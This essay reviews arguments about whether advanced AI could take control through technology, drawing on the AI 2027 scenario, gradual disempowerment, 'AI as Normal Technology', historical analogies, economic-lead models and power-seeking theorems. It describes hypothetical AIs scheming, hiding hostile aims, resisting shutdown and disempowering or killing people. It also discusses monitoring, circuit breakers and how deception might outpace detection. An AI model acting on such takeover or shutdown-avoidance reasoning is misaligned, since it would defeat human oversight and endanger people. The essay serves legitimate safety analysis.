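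In the ending where the race continues, Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to be loyal to Agent-4. Senior officials come to rely on Agent-5's advice. In 2028 it persuades the US military that China is building terrifying weapons with AI, while China's AI makes the same case about the US in Beijing, and both governments let AI into their armed forces. They also set up special economic zones where AI plans production and the usual regulations don't apply. Human workers build the factories, following instructions through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month and use most of their capacity to expand further.

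The AIs don't kill people until 2030, when they have no further use for them and release a biological weapon. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues place the loss of control much earlier. They say December 2027 is probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future, and that is before the zones exist. Their argument therefore depends more on the permissions that came before the weapon than on the weapon itself.

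Agent-5 is far more intelligent than any person, and its designs are generations ahead of human ones, so the story partly relies on the case for rapid invention. But the authors believe the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as an ordinary corporate lobbyist. Its arguments succeed because officials already want to hear them, largely out of fear of China.

### What the authors have revised

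Lifland said in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP, that the authors wanted *AI 2027* to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Its overall timing matched Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. When they published it, they still thought 2027 was the most likely year for AI to match people in all areas, but their median forecasts were later.

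They have since moved the dates in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and by July 2026 they had raised this to about 75 per cent. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved their forecasts slightly earlier again.

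A larger change came on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that 2027 will bring an AI researcher that a company would prefer to the best human team, unless somebody deliberately slows progress. They put the chance that AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration due to AI. By their reckoning, this puts the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large had a chance of under 4 per cent in even the most aggressive of their model forecasts. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, so the new dates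 depend heavily on one uncertain estimate.

All these revisions concern the automation of research and office work. They have much less bearing on how fast robot factories could multiply, or whether a government would let an AI run its weapons. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues clearly think that governments could refuse. Their *AI 2040* (2026) recommends a plan under which the United States and China act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

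### Losing control with nobody planning it

Agent-5 schemes to get its factories, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control even if no AI schemed. They observe that economies, states and cultures mostly give people something close to what they want. Some of this comes from deliberate choices, such as voting or boycotting a company. Much of the rest, they argue, comes from these systems' need for human labour and thought. A government that relies on its citizens to staff its offices and pay its taxes has a reason to keep them alive and fairly content, whether or not it cares about them.

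AI could remove that reason. In the United States, wages and other payments to workers have stayed at around 60 per cent of national output for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Past machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others. If AI could do nearly all mental work better and more cheaply, there might be no other tasks to move to. People would then lose their main source of income, their influence as customers and the leverage they get from strikes.

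Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision falls behind one that doesn't. Investors prefer businesses that can add workers by copying them. Young people stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which leaves employers with fewer people to hire and more reason to automate. Governments might not step in, because companies made rich by AI could use their money to influence law and public opinion, and a state that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less need to listen to voters.

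The outcome could be comfortable for a while. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich through investments or state payments but decide less and less, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. They think the process could end in human extinction, and that making each AI do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent it, because every AI could obey its owner while competition between owners pushed people out.

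This argument does not assume that an AI has reason to seek better technology or to prevent interruption, which are the first and last steps of the four-step argument. Instead, firms and states push for better technology and adopt it for their own purposes. But Kulveit and colleagues do need to assume that institutions serve people chiefly because the institutions depend on them. That seems too strong as a general rule. Many governments look after retired people, who do no paid work, partly because they vote. But pensioners live in countries that working people run, and nobody has seen a state in which almost no one's work was needed.

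*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also criticises accounts like *Gradual Disempowerment* for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose their power. That loss of power might interrupt the advance. Unemployed customers buy less, which would cut the profits that pay for new data centres, and angry voters could block permits for building them while their votes still counted. For the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* to hold, AI-run businesses would need to find other customers or sources of money before either of those things happened.

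### Warning, consent and where to step in

Yudkowsky and Soares would agree with most of these writers that the decisive change comes when AIs no longer need people to keep them running, and that an AI with hostile aims would hide those aims until then. They disagree about how an AI would reach that point. A secret invention could make an AI independent without anyone outside its data centre noticing. Growth through industry would probably take several years and involve building mines, power lines and factories that inspectors can count.

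That extra warning helps only if somebody acts on it. Karnofsky expected warning signs but compared the situation to a civil war, in which people can quickly go from grumbling to fighting once they see a chance to win. In *AI 2027*, the warning even reaches the newspapers.

The route through industry also gives people more chances to refuse, because somebody has to sell the land, connect the electricity, sign the military contract and exempt the zone from regulation. But a single refusal may achieve little if a rival company or country agrees. This is why fear of China drives so much of the plot in *AI 2027*, and why Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist automation to be displaced by those who adopt it.

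If the danger lay only in rapid invention, the place to intervene would be the laboratory, before an AI could design things that people don't understand. If the danger lies in growth, people can also intervene when they decide whether an AI may command weapons, own servers that nobody else can switch off, or run a factory with no human staff. Gradual disempowerment calls instead for protecting people's income and political influence while they still have the power to insist on it. The number of robots would be a poor guide to when to act, because in *AI 2027* people lose their last good chance of control before the first special economic zone opens.

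## The case that a technical lead does not bring control

Critics can accept that AI will become very capable, but they reject the earlier arguments' assumption that much better technology is almost the same as control. They argue that an AI that invents faster or builds more factories gains power only if people give it resources and authority, and that rivals can copy its technology or hit back.

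### Capability and power

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment and argue that people owe theirs to tools and knowledge. Modern people differ little in body or brain from their distant ancestors, yet they can change the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue for comparing an AI with people who are using AI, rather than with an unaided person, and see no useful sense in which the AI alone is more intelligent.

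Narayanan and Kapoor divide the feared loss of control into two steps: growing capability gives AI systems more power, and the powerful systems then escape control. They expect capability to keep growing, so they think people must interrupt one of the steps. They say that writers who fear superintelligence assume a capable enough AI will get power anyway, and so concentrate on giving it safe goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep it from getting the power. They would give each system only the access its task requires, monitor it as it runs, and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically. They don't want a person to approve every action, because the approver could easily start approving actions without checking them.

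Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence comes from how slowly organisations adopt new technology. Electric power brought factories little benefit for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, until owners reorganised their buildings and workforces around it. AlphaZero learned to play superhuman chess within hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades, because developers couldn't let unreliable cars learn from mistakes on busy roads. They expect AI to gain authority over important decisions slowly, as with self-driving cars. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anybody trusted it with a factory.

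Bostrom's treacherous turn directly challenges this example, since a robot that understood its position would pay for the paperclips. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such deception an engineering problem. They point out that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to help catch it lying. The two sides therefore disagree about whether detection will keep up with deception, which the history of electric motors can't settle.

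Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, it would be harder for an AI to gain power through persuasion. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that these predictions have already failed or soon will, though it accepts that they may be closer to right about the labour market of 2035. Even if they are right about persuasion, that might offer little protection. The AI in *AI 2027* only needs to be as persuasive as a lobbyist when officials already want to hear its advice.

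The largest gap in the essay is military AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave out because they think it needs its own deeper analysis. Armed forces are the most direct means of taking control, and a government that fears a rival may not wait two decades for proof that a weapon works.

### What they now accept about fast progress

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor expected automation to take over AI research gradually, and rejected the idea of a sudden takeoff. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan now expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and have founded a research organisation, STABL, to try to measure progress towards it. They still doubt that current systems can do open-ended research. AI agents have improved rapidly on tasks whose answers are easy to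 check, but expert reviewers rejected the research papers that agents produced in the group's first tests.

They still claim that people and organisations change slowly, and that this limits how fast AI can transform society. They don't think these limits are fixed. If clinical trials delay new medicines, for example, they want to know whether trials could be made faster and more efficient. That is sensible advice for medicine, but it shows that people can deliberately remove a bottleneck, and some bottlenecks are also safety checks.

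Kapoor and colleagues' case now depends more heavily on what happens after an AI leaves the laboratory, which is a weakness when the subject is control. A company that uses its own AI for research needs no regulator's approval and doesn't have to wait for customers to change their habits. Kapoor and colleagues can reply that the AI would still be confined to the company's computers, and that getting from there to power over an army or an electricity grid would involve many other organisations. They also want society to become more resilient, so that its safety doesn't depend on every AI having the right goals.

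### Weapons, disease and allies in Mexico

Yudkowsky and Soares use the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs to show what a technical advantage can do. The events of 1520 and 1521 let us roughly separate that advantage from the other causes of the conquest.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, steel swords, horses, crossbows and a few guns. He soon gained the support of Tlaxcala, a state that had been at war with the Aztecs for decades. He entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, without a battle and took its ruler hostage, but his weapons weren't enough to hold the city. In June 1520 the inhabitants drove him out and killed hundreds of his men, though he had about as many Spanish soldiers and much the same weapons as he had at the final siege a year later.

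By the summer of 1521, smallpox had killed a large part of the capital's population, and Cortés had won over many more of the surrounding cities. The disease had reached the capital in the autumn of 1520 and killed the new ruler, Cuitláhuac. It also killed people on Cortés's side, including leaders in Tlaxcala, but the Spanish suffered much less because many of them had survived it as children.

Technology did make a difference. Horsemen helped the survivors of the 1520 retreat break through an Aztec army at Otumba. For the siege, Cortés had 13 small warships built, which helped him cut off food to the island city. Tlaxcala had also fought the Aztecs for decades without the Spanish and failed to defeat them. Most plausibly, Spanish weapons kept a small force alive and made it worth joining, while local armies and disease contributed most to the victory.

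Cortés's local allies supplied most of his soldiers, which weakens the claim that an inventor can simply overpower everyone else. But this isn't very reassuring, because Spain ruled Mexico for the next three centuries. An AI might similarly get people to do most of the fighting by offering each group an advantage over its rivals. The comparison is limited because Cortés had a kingdom that could send more ships and men, while an AI that had escaped its developer would have no such homeland unless people gave it one.

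### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. It also had the world's largest economy, and its factories had survived the war undamaged. Yet during those four years, communists took power in Czechoslovakia, and Stalin blockaded West Berlin.

One reason is that the lead was smaller than it looked. The United States had about nine bombs in the middle of 1946 and about 50 two years later, with few aircraft able to carry them. In May 1949, a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but wouldn't by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. Soviet troops could meanwhile have overrun much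 of western Europe.

The other reason is that American leaders didn't try to take over the world. In 1946, they proposed international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening war to make it agree, but Washington didn't adopt the idea. Voters were tired of war, and the government had strong reasons not to start another because it valued its allies.

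The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, yet it did not gain control over the others. People who separate capability from power see this as evidence that inventing a weapon is far from enough to control other countries. Those who fear an AI takeover can answer that the monopoly was a poor test, because a few dozen bombs fell well short of a decisive strategic advantage and American restraint came partly from human values that an AI might lack. The monopoly is good evidence that one great invention may not bring control, but it reveals little about what an actor with many such inventions and no scruples could do.

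The American lead in nuclear weapons also ended quickly. Soviet spies inside the American project and the knowledge that a bomb was possible both helped the Soviet Union catch up sooner. Once each country had enough weapons to retaliate after a first strike, a technical lead in other fields no longer offered an easy route to victory.

A simple calculation shows how demanding it would be to overcome nuclear deterrence. Suppose that 100 of an opponent's missiles survive an attack, and that the attacker's defences stop each one with a probability of 99 per cent, independently of the rest. The chance of stopping them all is

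0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 per cent.

To raise that chance to 99 per cent, the defences would need a 99.99 per cent chance of stopping each missile. The attacker would also have to trust defences that it had never used against a real attack. More advanced technology might offer other options, such as tracking submarines or disabling command systems, but these would have to work almost perfectly and almost at once. Deterrence is much less useful against a rival that gets richer without ever attacking.

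### When an economic lead lasts

In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the research organisation RAND, asks when that kind of lead would keep growing. Sytsma models two rival blocs of countries, a leader and a follower, with AI that can replace human workers in any job. The model tracks the leader's advantage in AI quality, in how widely its economy uses AI, and in the hardware available to run it.

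These advantages can reinforce one another. Better AI encourages wider use, which provides experience that improves the AI and income that pays for more hardware. But other forces close the gap. The follower copies the technology, its businesses learn to use it, and shortages of chips or electricity slow the leader.

Without the hardware limit, and once the initial head start is over, the central part of the model comes down to two equations:

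yearly change in x = −ax + Lz

yearly change in z = Sx − bz

Here x is the lead in technology and z the lead in use, both on a logarithmic scale. Left alone, they would fade at rates a and b. L measures how much wider use improves the technology, and S how much better technology widens use. If z settles at the level where it stops changing, it equals Sx/b. Putting that into the first equation gives a yearly change in x of (LS/b − a)x, so when a and b are positive the lead grows if

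L × S > a × b.

Suppose both leads would halve every five years if left alone. Then a and b are each about 0.14, and their product is about 0.02. If L and S are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead fades. If they are both 0.2, their product is 0.04 and the lead grows.

Sytsma finds two main routes to a lasting lead. One is an intelligence explosion, in which a technology lead helps the leader extend that lead. The other is accumulation, in which the follower can copy the technology, but the leader turns its gains into hardware, wider use and further learning faster than the follower catches up. Accumulation does not require runaway self-improvement, and a hardware shortage can even help the leader if no one else can afford to overcome it.

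Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. The table gives the results after 20 years for the shortest and longest head starts.

| Head start | How fast investment responds | Lead fades | Lead lasts but stays below 100-fold | Leader reaches 100 times the follower's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Slowly | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 3 months | Quickly | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
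| 24 months | Slowly | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |
| 24 months | Quickly | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |

A longer head start makes a lasting lead larger but hardly affects whether a lead lasts. In the middle group of runs, the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer than the follower after 20 years. To become 100 times richer, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for two decades.

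The percentages are shares of simulations, not probabilities. Sytsma drew the rate at which a technology lead fades or reinforces itself evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. Any value above zero counts as an intelligence explosion, so about five-eighths of the runs include one from the outset. L and S were drawn evenly from 0 to 1, and about nine in ten such draws would meet the condition for growth in the five-year example above. The high share of lasting leads therefore depends heavily on the chosen ranges, and Sytsma acknowledges that L and S have no empirical precedent.

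In the model, an intelligence explosion was present in 96 per cent of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, and those runs took about ten years on average to reach it. Accumulation alone reached it more slowly and much less often. Leads fade when rivals learn quickly, when wider use does little to improve the technology, or when hardware limits growth and the leader can't overcome those limits by spending more.

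Sytsma also tested a scenario in which the follower acts only after the leader has become five times richer. A medium-strength effort to restrict the leader's computing power and slow its investment prevented a 100-fold gap in 67.5 per cent of the runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only 6.2 per cent of those with one. The first figure comes from fewer than 100 runs. Still, the difference partly supports both sides. Ordinary economic leads give rivals time to respond, but strong enough feedback in AI research could remove that time.

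Some evidence suggests that AI leads currently fade. The UK government's AI Security Institute found in 2026 that models anyone can download had narrowed the gap with the best closed models in cyber ability since its 2025 tests, when they were 6 to 10 months behind. It cautioned that downloadable models might not match the closed models' more recent jumps.

Sytsma does not claim that a much richer bloc could force others to obey. A government can be far behind economically and still control its own country. North Korea's economy is less than a hundredth the size of the American one, but its nuclear weapons and its ability to shell Seoul make it very dangerous to attack.

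### When the leader depends on people

Sytsma assumes that people keep control of their AI, so the leader in the model is always a human society. An AI would be in a weaker position than a state with the same technical lead, because its opponents may own the building it runs in and be able to turn off its electricity, which the Soviet Union couldn't do to America in 1946.

An AI also has no automatic claim to the money it makes. Accumulation works for a state because it can spend its extra income on more hardware. When hardware limits the use of AI and investment responds quickly, Sytsma's condition for a lead to keep growing is

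L × m > a × (c − m),

where m measures how strongly income turns into hardware and c is the rate at which a hardware lead fades. In one of Sytsma's examples, L is 0.9, a and c are both 0.2, and m is 0.1. The left side is 0.09 and the right side 0.02, so the lead grows. Now suppose, as a rough analogy, that people let an AI direct only a quarter of that investment for its own purposes. With m at 0.025, the left side is about 0.023 and the right side 0.035, so the AI's own lead fades even though its owners may be getting richer.

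By the same arithmetic, the AI's lead would start to grow if owners gradually gave it control of more than about 36 per cent of the investment. They might do so because it invested better than they did, and each increase could look reasonable. The robot industry described earlier would also reduce the AI's need for people.

An AI and the people who use it can depend on each other. A hospital or power company that relied on an AI might be unable to switch it off without causing serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that this is a reason to keep backups and limit each system's access now, before anybody depends on it that much.

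Nuclear deterrence also works differently against an AI, because it depends on knowing who attacked and having something to strike in return. If the AI ran in the data centres of the country that owns the missiles, there would be no foreign capital city to target, and it might act through people who didn't know who they were helping. But a nuclear war would destroy power grids and chip factories, so an AI that still needed them would have a strong reason not to provoke one.

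### Attack and defence in computer networks

If attackers and defenders get the same tools, a technical advance need not favour the attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI often helps defenders more, because they can search their own systems for flaws and fix them before anyone exploits them. Cyber security is the best place to check this, since AI has advanced very quickly there. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20 per cent of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026.

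Attackers have gained a great deal from the same progress. In the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), researchers switched off the safeguards that normally restrict hacking by OpenAI's models and tested them on a simulated company network they had designed to be secure, with no deliberately planted way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, once in little more than five hours and for about $50 of computing. Earlier that year, the first model to complete an older test network succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

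No security team was watching the network during the test, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company might notice the intruder, cut its connection and change the passwords. The results show that AI can find a way into a carefully built network on its own, but not how often it would succeed against people or other AI systems trying to stop it. Breaking into an office network also would not give an AI control of an army or a factory.

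Defenders, meanwhile, can find flaws faster than they can deal with them. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, examined Anthropic's public record of flaws its AI had found in other people's software. It counted 37,966 findings, of which 217 were marked as fixed. Nearly 12,000 findings had been added since September, but only 15 fixes.

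Those figures make the defenders' position look worse than it is. The record covers only open-source software, and Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that it misses flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Many findings are also unconfirmed. In October, Anthropic said its staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates, and VulnCheck found duplicates and withdrawn reports in the total.

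Even so, the delay matters, because an attacker needs only one flaw that somebody has left open. Software maintainers have to check that a flaw is real, write a repair that doesn't break anything else and get users to install it. This is the slow organisational change that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, and here it works against the defenders. They could shorten the delay by letting AI write and install more of the repairs. The UK government may come closer to this as it tries out advanced AI models in its own cyber defence.

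That solution works only if the defending AI is on the defenders' side. A company can reasonably expect its AI to help against human criminals or a hostile state. But if the attacker is an AI seeking control, the company's defender might be another copy of the same model, with the same hidden aims and permission to change the company's software.

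## Would an AI seek technology at humanity's expense?

An AI that guards a company's network will turn on its owners only if it has some reason to. Writers who argue about rapid invention, robot industry or military force mostly assume it has one. Bostrom's thesis that better technology serves many final goals provides part of the reason, but an AI could find technology useful without being willing to pursue it at everyone else's expense.

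### Useful, wanted, or wanted at any price

The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits the thesis into claims of increasing strength. Applied to technology, they are:

1. Better technology would help to achieve a wide range of final goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would pursue it.
3. They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power, with catastrophic results.

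Money illustrates the difference between these claims. It helps with most people's goals, and most people work for it. But few would rob a bank, even if they were sure of getting away with it, because they also care about other people, fairness and the law. Fewer still want to rule the world. Thorstad argues that to establish the third claim for AI, somebody must show that many AIs would care so little about people that they would be willing to disempower them to achieve their goals.

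The usual answer is that developers will accidentally give AIs the wrong goals. Thorstad agrees that small errors are likely, since an AI that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would already have a faulty goal. A catastrophe would require a much larger error. The AI would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value something else so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighed the harm.

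The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an error of that size, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives every living person tumours so that it can test its drugs. Thorstad thinks this example suits a machine whose goal is a simple formula better than one that has learned from vast amounts of human writing. When he put the case to the language model GPT-4o, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The answer shows that the model knew what people would want. Bostrom already accepted that a superintelligence would know this, but he doubted that it would care, and a conversation can't settle whether it would.

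### Counting what a tool makes possible

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that most goals give an agent reason to seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known result in 2021, in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power".

Suppose an AI can accept or refuse a tool. With the tool, it can bring about any one of three outcomes. Without the tool, it gets a fourth. Because nobody knows the AI's goal, suppose also that the values it places on the four outcomes are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be its favourite, so there is a 75 per cent chance that the AI needs the tool to get its favourite. If the tool opened 99 outcomes instead of three, the chance would be 99 per cent.

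Turner and colleagues reach a similar result by rearranging an agent's values. Any four values, say 3, 2, 1 and 0, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and 18 of these give the 3 to an outcome that requires the tool. "Most" goals favour the tool in the sense that most rearrangements of a given goal do.

They define power as an agent's average ability to achieve goals from a given position. In Thorstad's presentation, the power of a position s is

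(1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(s) − R(s)].

V(s) is the total reward an agent would collect from s onwards if it pursued its goal perfectly, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now. The average runs over the goals the agent might have. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, measures how patient the agent is. Subtracting R(s) leaves only the reward the agent can still influence, and the fraction in front keeps the total finite as the agent becomes very patient.

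Suppose the rewards in the example are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the AI stays forever in the outcome it picks. Its power is then 0.75 with the tool, the average of the best of three draws, and 0.5 without it.

Turner and colleagues proved two theorems about how an agent's options affect its power. If every option the agent has in one position has a counterpart in a second position, the second gives it at least as much power for most goals. Moving to the position with more options is also the best choice for at least as many goals as moving to the other, provided that the two moves lead to separate regions that the agent can't reach in any other way. Many models represent shutdown as a state that leads only to itself. In those models, shutdown leaves the agent with fewer options, as refusing a useful tool would, so avoiding it is the better choice for most goals.

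The three-in-four figure is fragile, as some changes to the example show. They assume values spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Change to the example | Chance that accepting the tool is better |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| The tool costs the AI 0.25 | 50% |
| The AI can't choose which of the three outcomes it gets | 50% |
| The AI values the tool's three outcomes equally | 50% |
| Refusing the tool leaves nine outcomes to choose from | 25% |

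The result therefore holds only if the tool takes few resources, is controllable, and opens more outcomes that differ in ways the AI cares about than refusing it does. It also holds only if nobody has shaped the AI's values. If developers had trained the AI to prefer the fourth outcome, it would refuse the tool no matter how many other outcomes the tool made possible.

Nothing in the example makes the tool's outcomes bad for people, either. Turner and colleagues conjectured that patient agents would tend to gather resources to the detriment of others, but they didn't prove it.

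### Dreamland and the lucky agent

One of Thorstad's three challenges to the theorems is that they help to explain why an AI that wanted to disempower people would resist being switched off, but not why it would want to disempower them. An agent that hoped to save the whales would also benefit from power in Turner's sense. This objection seems right about conquest, but it dismisses the risk of conflict a little too quickly. If most goals did favour avoiding shutdown, many AIs would have a reason to oppose the people trying to shut them down, even if they had no wish to rule anybody.

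Another challenge is a thought experiment called Dreamland. In it, developers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of states in which the AI does harmless things such as counting sheep. The AI can move freely around the network but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it offers more options than the rest of the world, so by Turner's reasoning most agents should prefer to go there. Adding 16 such states to the example with the tool would give 20 outcomes. The AI's preferred outcome would be in Dreamland 80 per cent of the time and would require the tool only 15 per cent of the time.

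If that worked, developers could easily remove the danger by telling AIs about Dreamland. If it didn't, that would probably be because a clever AI would see that 16 ways of counting sheep are much alike. In that case, the number of states isn't what matters, and an AI wouldn't necessarily mind shutdown just because it is represented as one state in a model.

The second answer is much more plausible, and it makes the argument that an AI would seek technology stronger than the argument that it would avoid shutdown. A cure for a disease, a faster computer and a spacecraft differ in ways that would matter for many goals. Whether those differences matter for a particular AI depends on its goal, and we can't determine that by counting.

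The last challenge is that the number of possible rearrangements of an agent's values doesn't show how likely the agent is to have them. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3 and nothing else above 2. Most rearrangements of its values would make it avoid shutdown, but it may not have come close to having any of them. Similarly, Thorstad values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more rearrangements that favor crime, but doesn't make Thorstad any more likely to commit one.

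This reply depends on training that works fairly well. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar weakened the assumption of arbitrary goals by considering only goals consistent with an agent's training. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) explains that they argued such an agent would still be likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. But Clark, a mathematician at Eastern University in Pennsylvania, points out that their result comes from analysis, not an experiment. It shows that good behaviour in training may not determine an agent's final goal, but it doesn't show which goals real training tends to produce.

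### Milk, billionaires and random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires are random, and still finds little reason to expect it to seek technology. For example, if Gallow's hypothetical AI, Sia, wanted only to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible, developing advanced technology first would delay the delivery.

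An agent also won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Being a billionaire would help Gallow in many ways, but Gallow is unlikely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the chance of failure. Some people reply that these drawbacks would be much smaller for a superintelligence seeking wealth or technology. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the drawbacks small is making an assumption about the agent's desires.

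That answer is only partly convincing. How much an agent minds losing an hour depends on its desires, but whether an invention takes an hour or a decade depends largely on the agent's skill. If Sia could design a faster delivery van in a second, even the person waiting for milk might benefit.

Gallow then looks for choices that Sia would be more likely to make if Sia's desires were random. Gallow models Sia's value for each possible history of the world as an independent random draw, distributed symmetrically around an average that is the same for every history. Given any two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. With three or more, some acts can be more likely than others to be Sia's favourite, and Gallow finds three such biases.

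Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance. A gamble mixes outcomes it likes with outcomes it dislikes, so the gamble's expected utility usually ends up near the middle and is seldom the best on offer. If Sia's values follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to

√(p₁² + p₂² + …),

where the p's are the probabilities of the act's possible outcomes. A certain outcome scores 1, while four equally likely outcomes score only 0.5. The effect can be small. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia chooses among three acts with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

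Sia is also biased towards keeping its desires in many simple cases, since a later self with different desires might choose something the present one likes less. It is also biased towards acts that leave it more choices later. For example, if Sia can take a prize today or wait for tomorrow's, and faces the same choice each day for many days, only one plan takes the first prize and all the others begin by waiting.

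Technological innovation is not on the list. Its results are often hard to predict, so the first bias may even count against it. The third doesn't necessarily favour it either, because, as Gallow warns, a bias towards possible choices isn't a bias towards safety or power. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that leaves it no further choices or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Sia would lean towards the roulette because it could lead to more choices. Wiping out humanity might even leave Sia with fewer choices, since other agents force it to make decisions.

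An obvious weakness is that none of Gallow's examples includes an action that makes later actions more effective, as technology does. When the acts are whole plans, the result about pairs of acts also doesn't show how likely the AI is to take a particular first step. In the example with the tool there are four plans, one for each outcome, and the AI is equally likely to prefer either member of any pair, but there is a three in four chance that its best plan starts with the tool.

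A tool can be useful to an AI even if it doesn't give the AI more decisions to make. Suppose an AI has ten moves to bring a dial from zero as close as possible to a target, and each move can turn the dial by up to 1 unit. The AI can instead use the first move to build a motor, after which each remaining move can turn the dial by up to 10 units. It can then reach any point within 90 units of zero, compared with 10 without the motor. If the target is equally likely to be anywhere from −100 to 100, the motor gets the AI closer 90 per cent of the time.

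Gallow could reply that inventors don't know whether a motor will work. But even if the motor fails half the time, wasting a move, an AI that wants to minimise its average distance from the target still does better to build it for 89 per cent of targets. A large gain in ability can outweigh a good deal of uncertainty.

The example depends on ambitious targets. If they all lay between −10 and 10, they would already be within reach, like the request for milk. The motor would then never help, and an AI that also cared about speed would have a reason not to build it.

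### Better than what?

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin makes a related objection to Bostrom's claim that most goals favour acquiring unlimited resources. Sharadin argues that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some alternative. Vast resources are better than none for almost any goal, but an AI will rarely face that choice. The danger depends on whether an AI would do better with vast resources than with moderate ones, and for many goals it would not. For example, someone who wants to buy a stick of gum right now does as well with one dollar as with a million.

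Likewise, an AI that can finish its task with an ordinary laboratory doesn't need self-replicating factories. Sharadin shows that "almost any goal" is too strong, which matters because Bostrom's argument is supposed to work without knowing what the goal is. But the danger might still come from a single sufficiently capable AI with a goal that always benefits from more technology.

### What remains of the thesis

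Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to state precisely what is true in the claim that agents seek power. Each way an agent could act produces a "lottery", a set of probabilities over final outcomes. An agent has more power in positions where it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

Tarsney tests four possible definitions of "wider" on a random agent, which maximises expected utility and could have any goal except complete indifference. The distribution of possible goals favours no outcome over another and rules none of them out.

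| What the stronger position offers | How likely a random agent is to choose it |
|---|---|
| All the lotteries of the weaker position, and more | More likely than the weaker one |
| An improvement on the weaker position in every direction | Certain, or as good as certain |
| A copy of the weaker position's lotteries with the outcomes relabelled, and more | At least as likely as the weaker one |
| A relabelled copy, improved in every direction | More likely than the weaker one |

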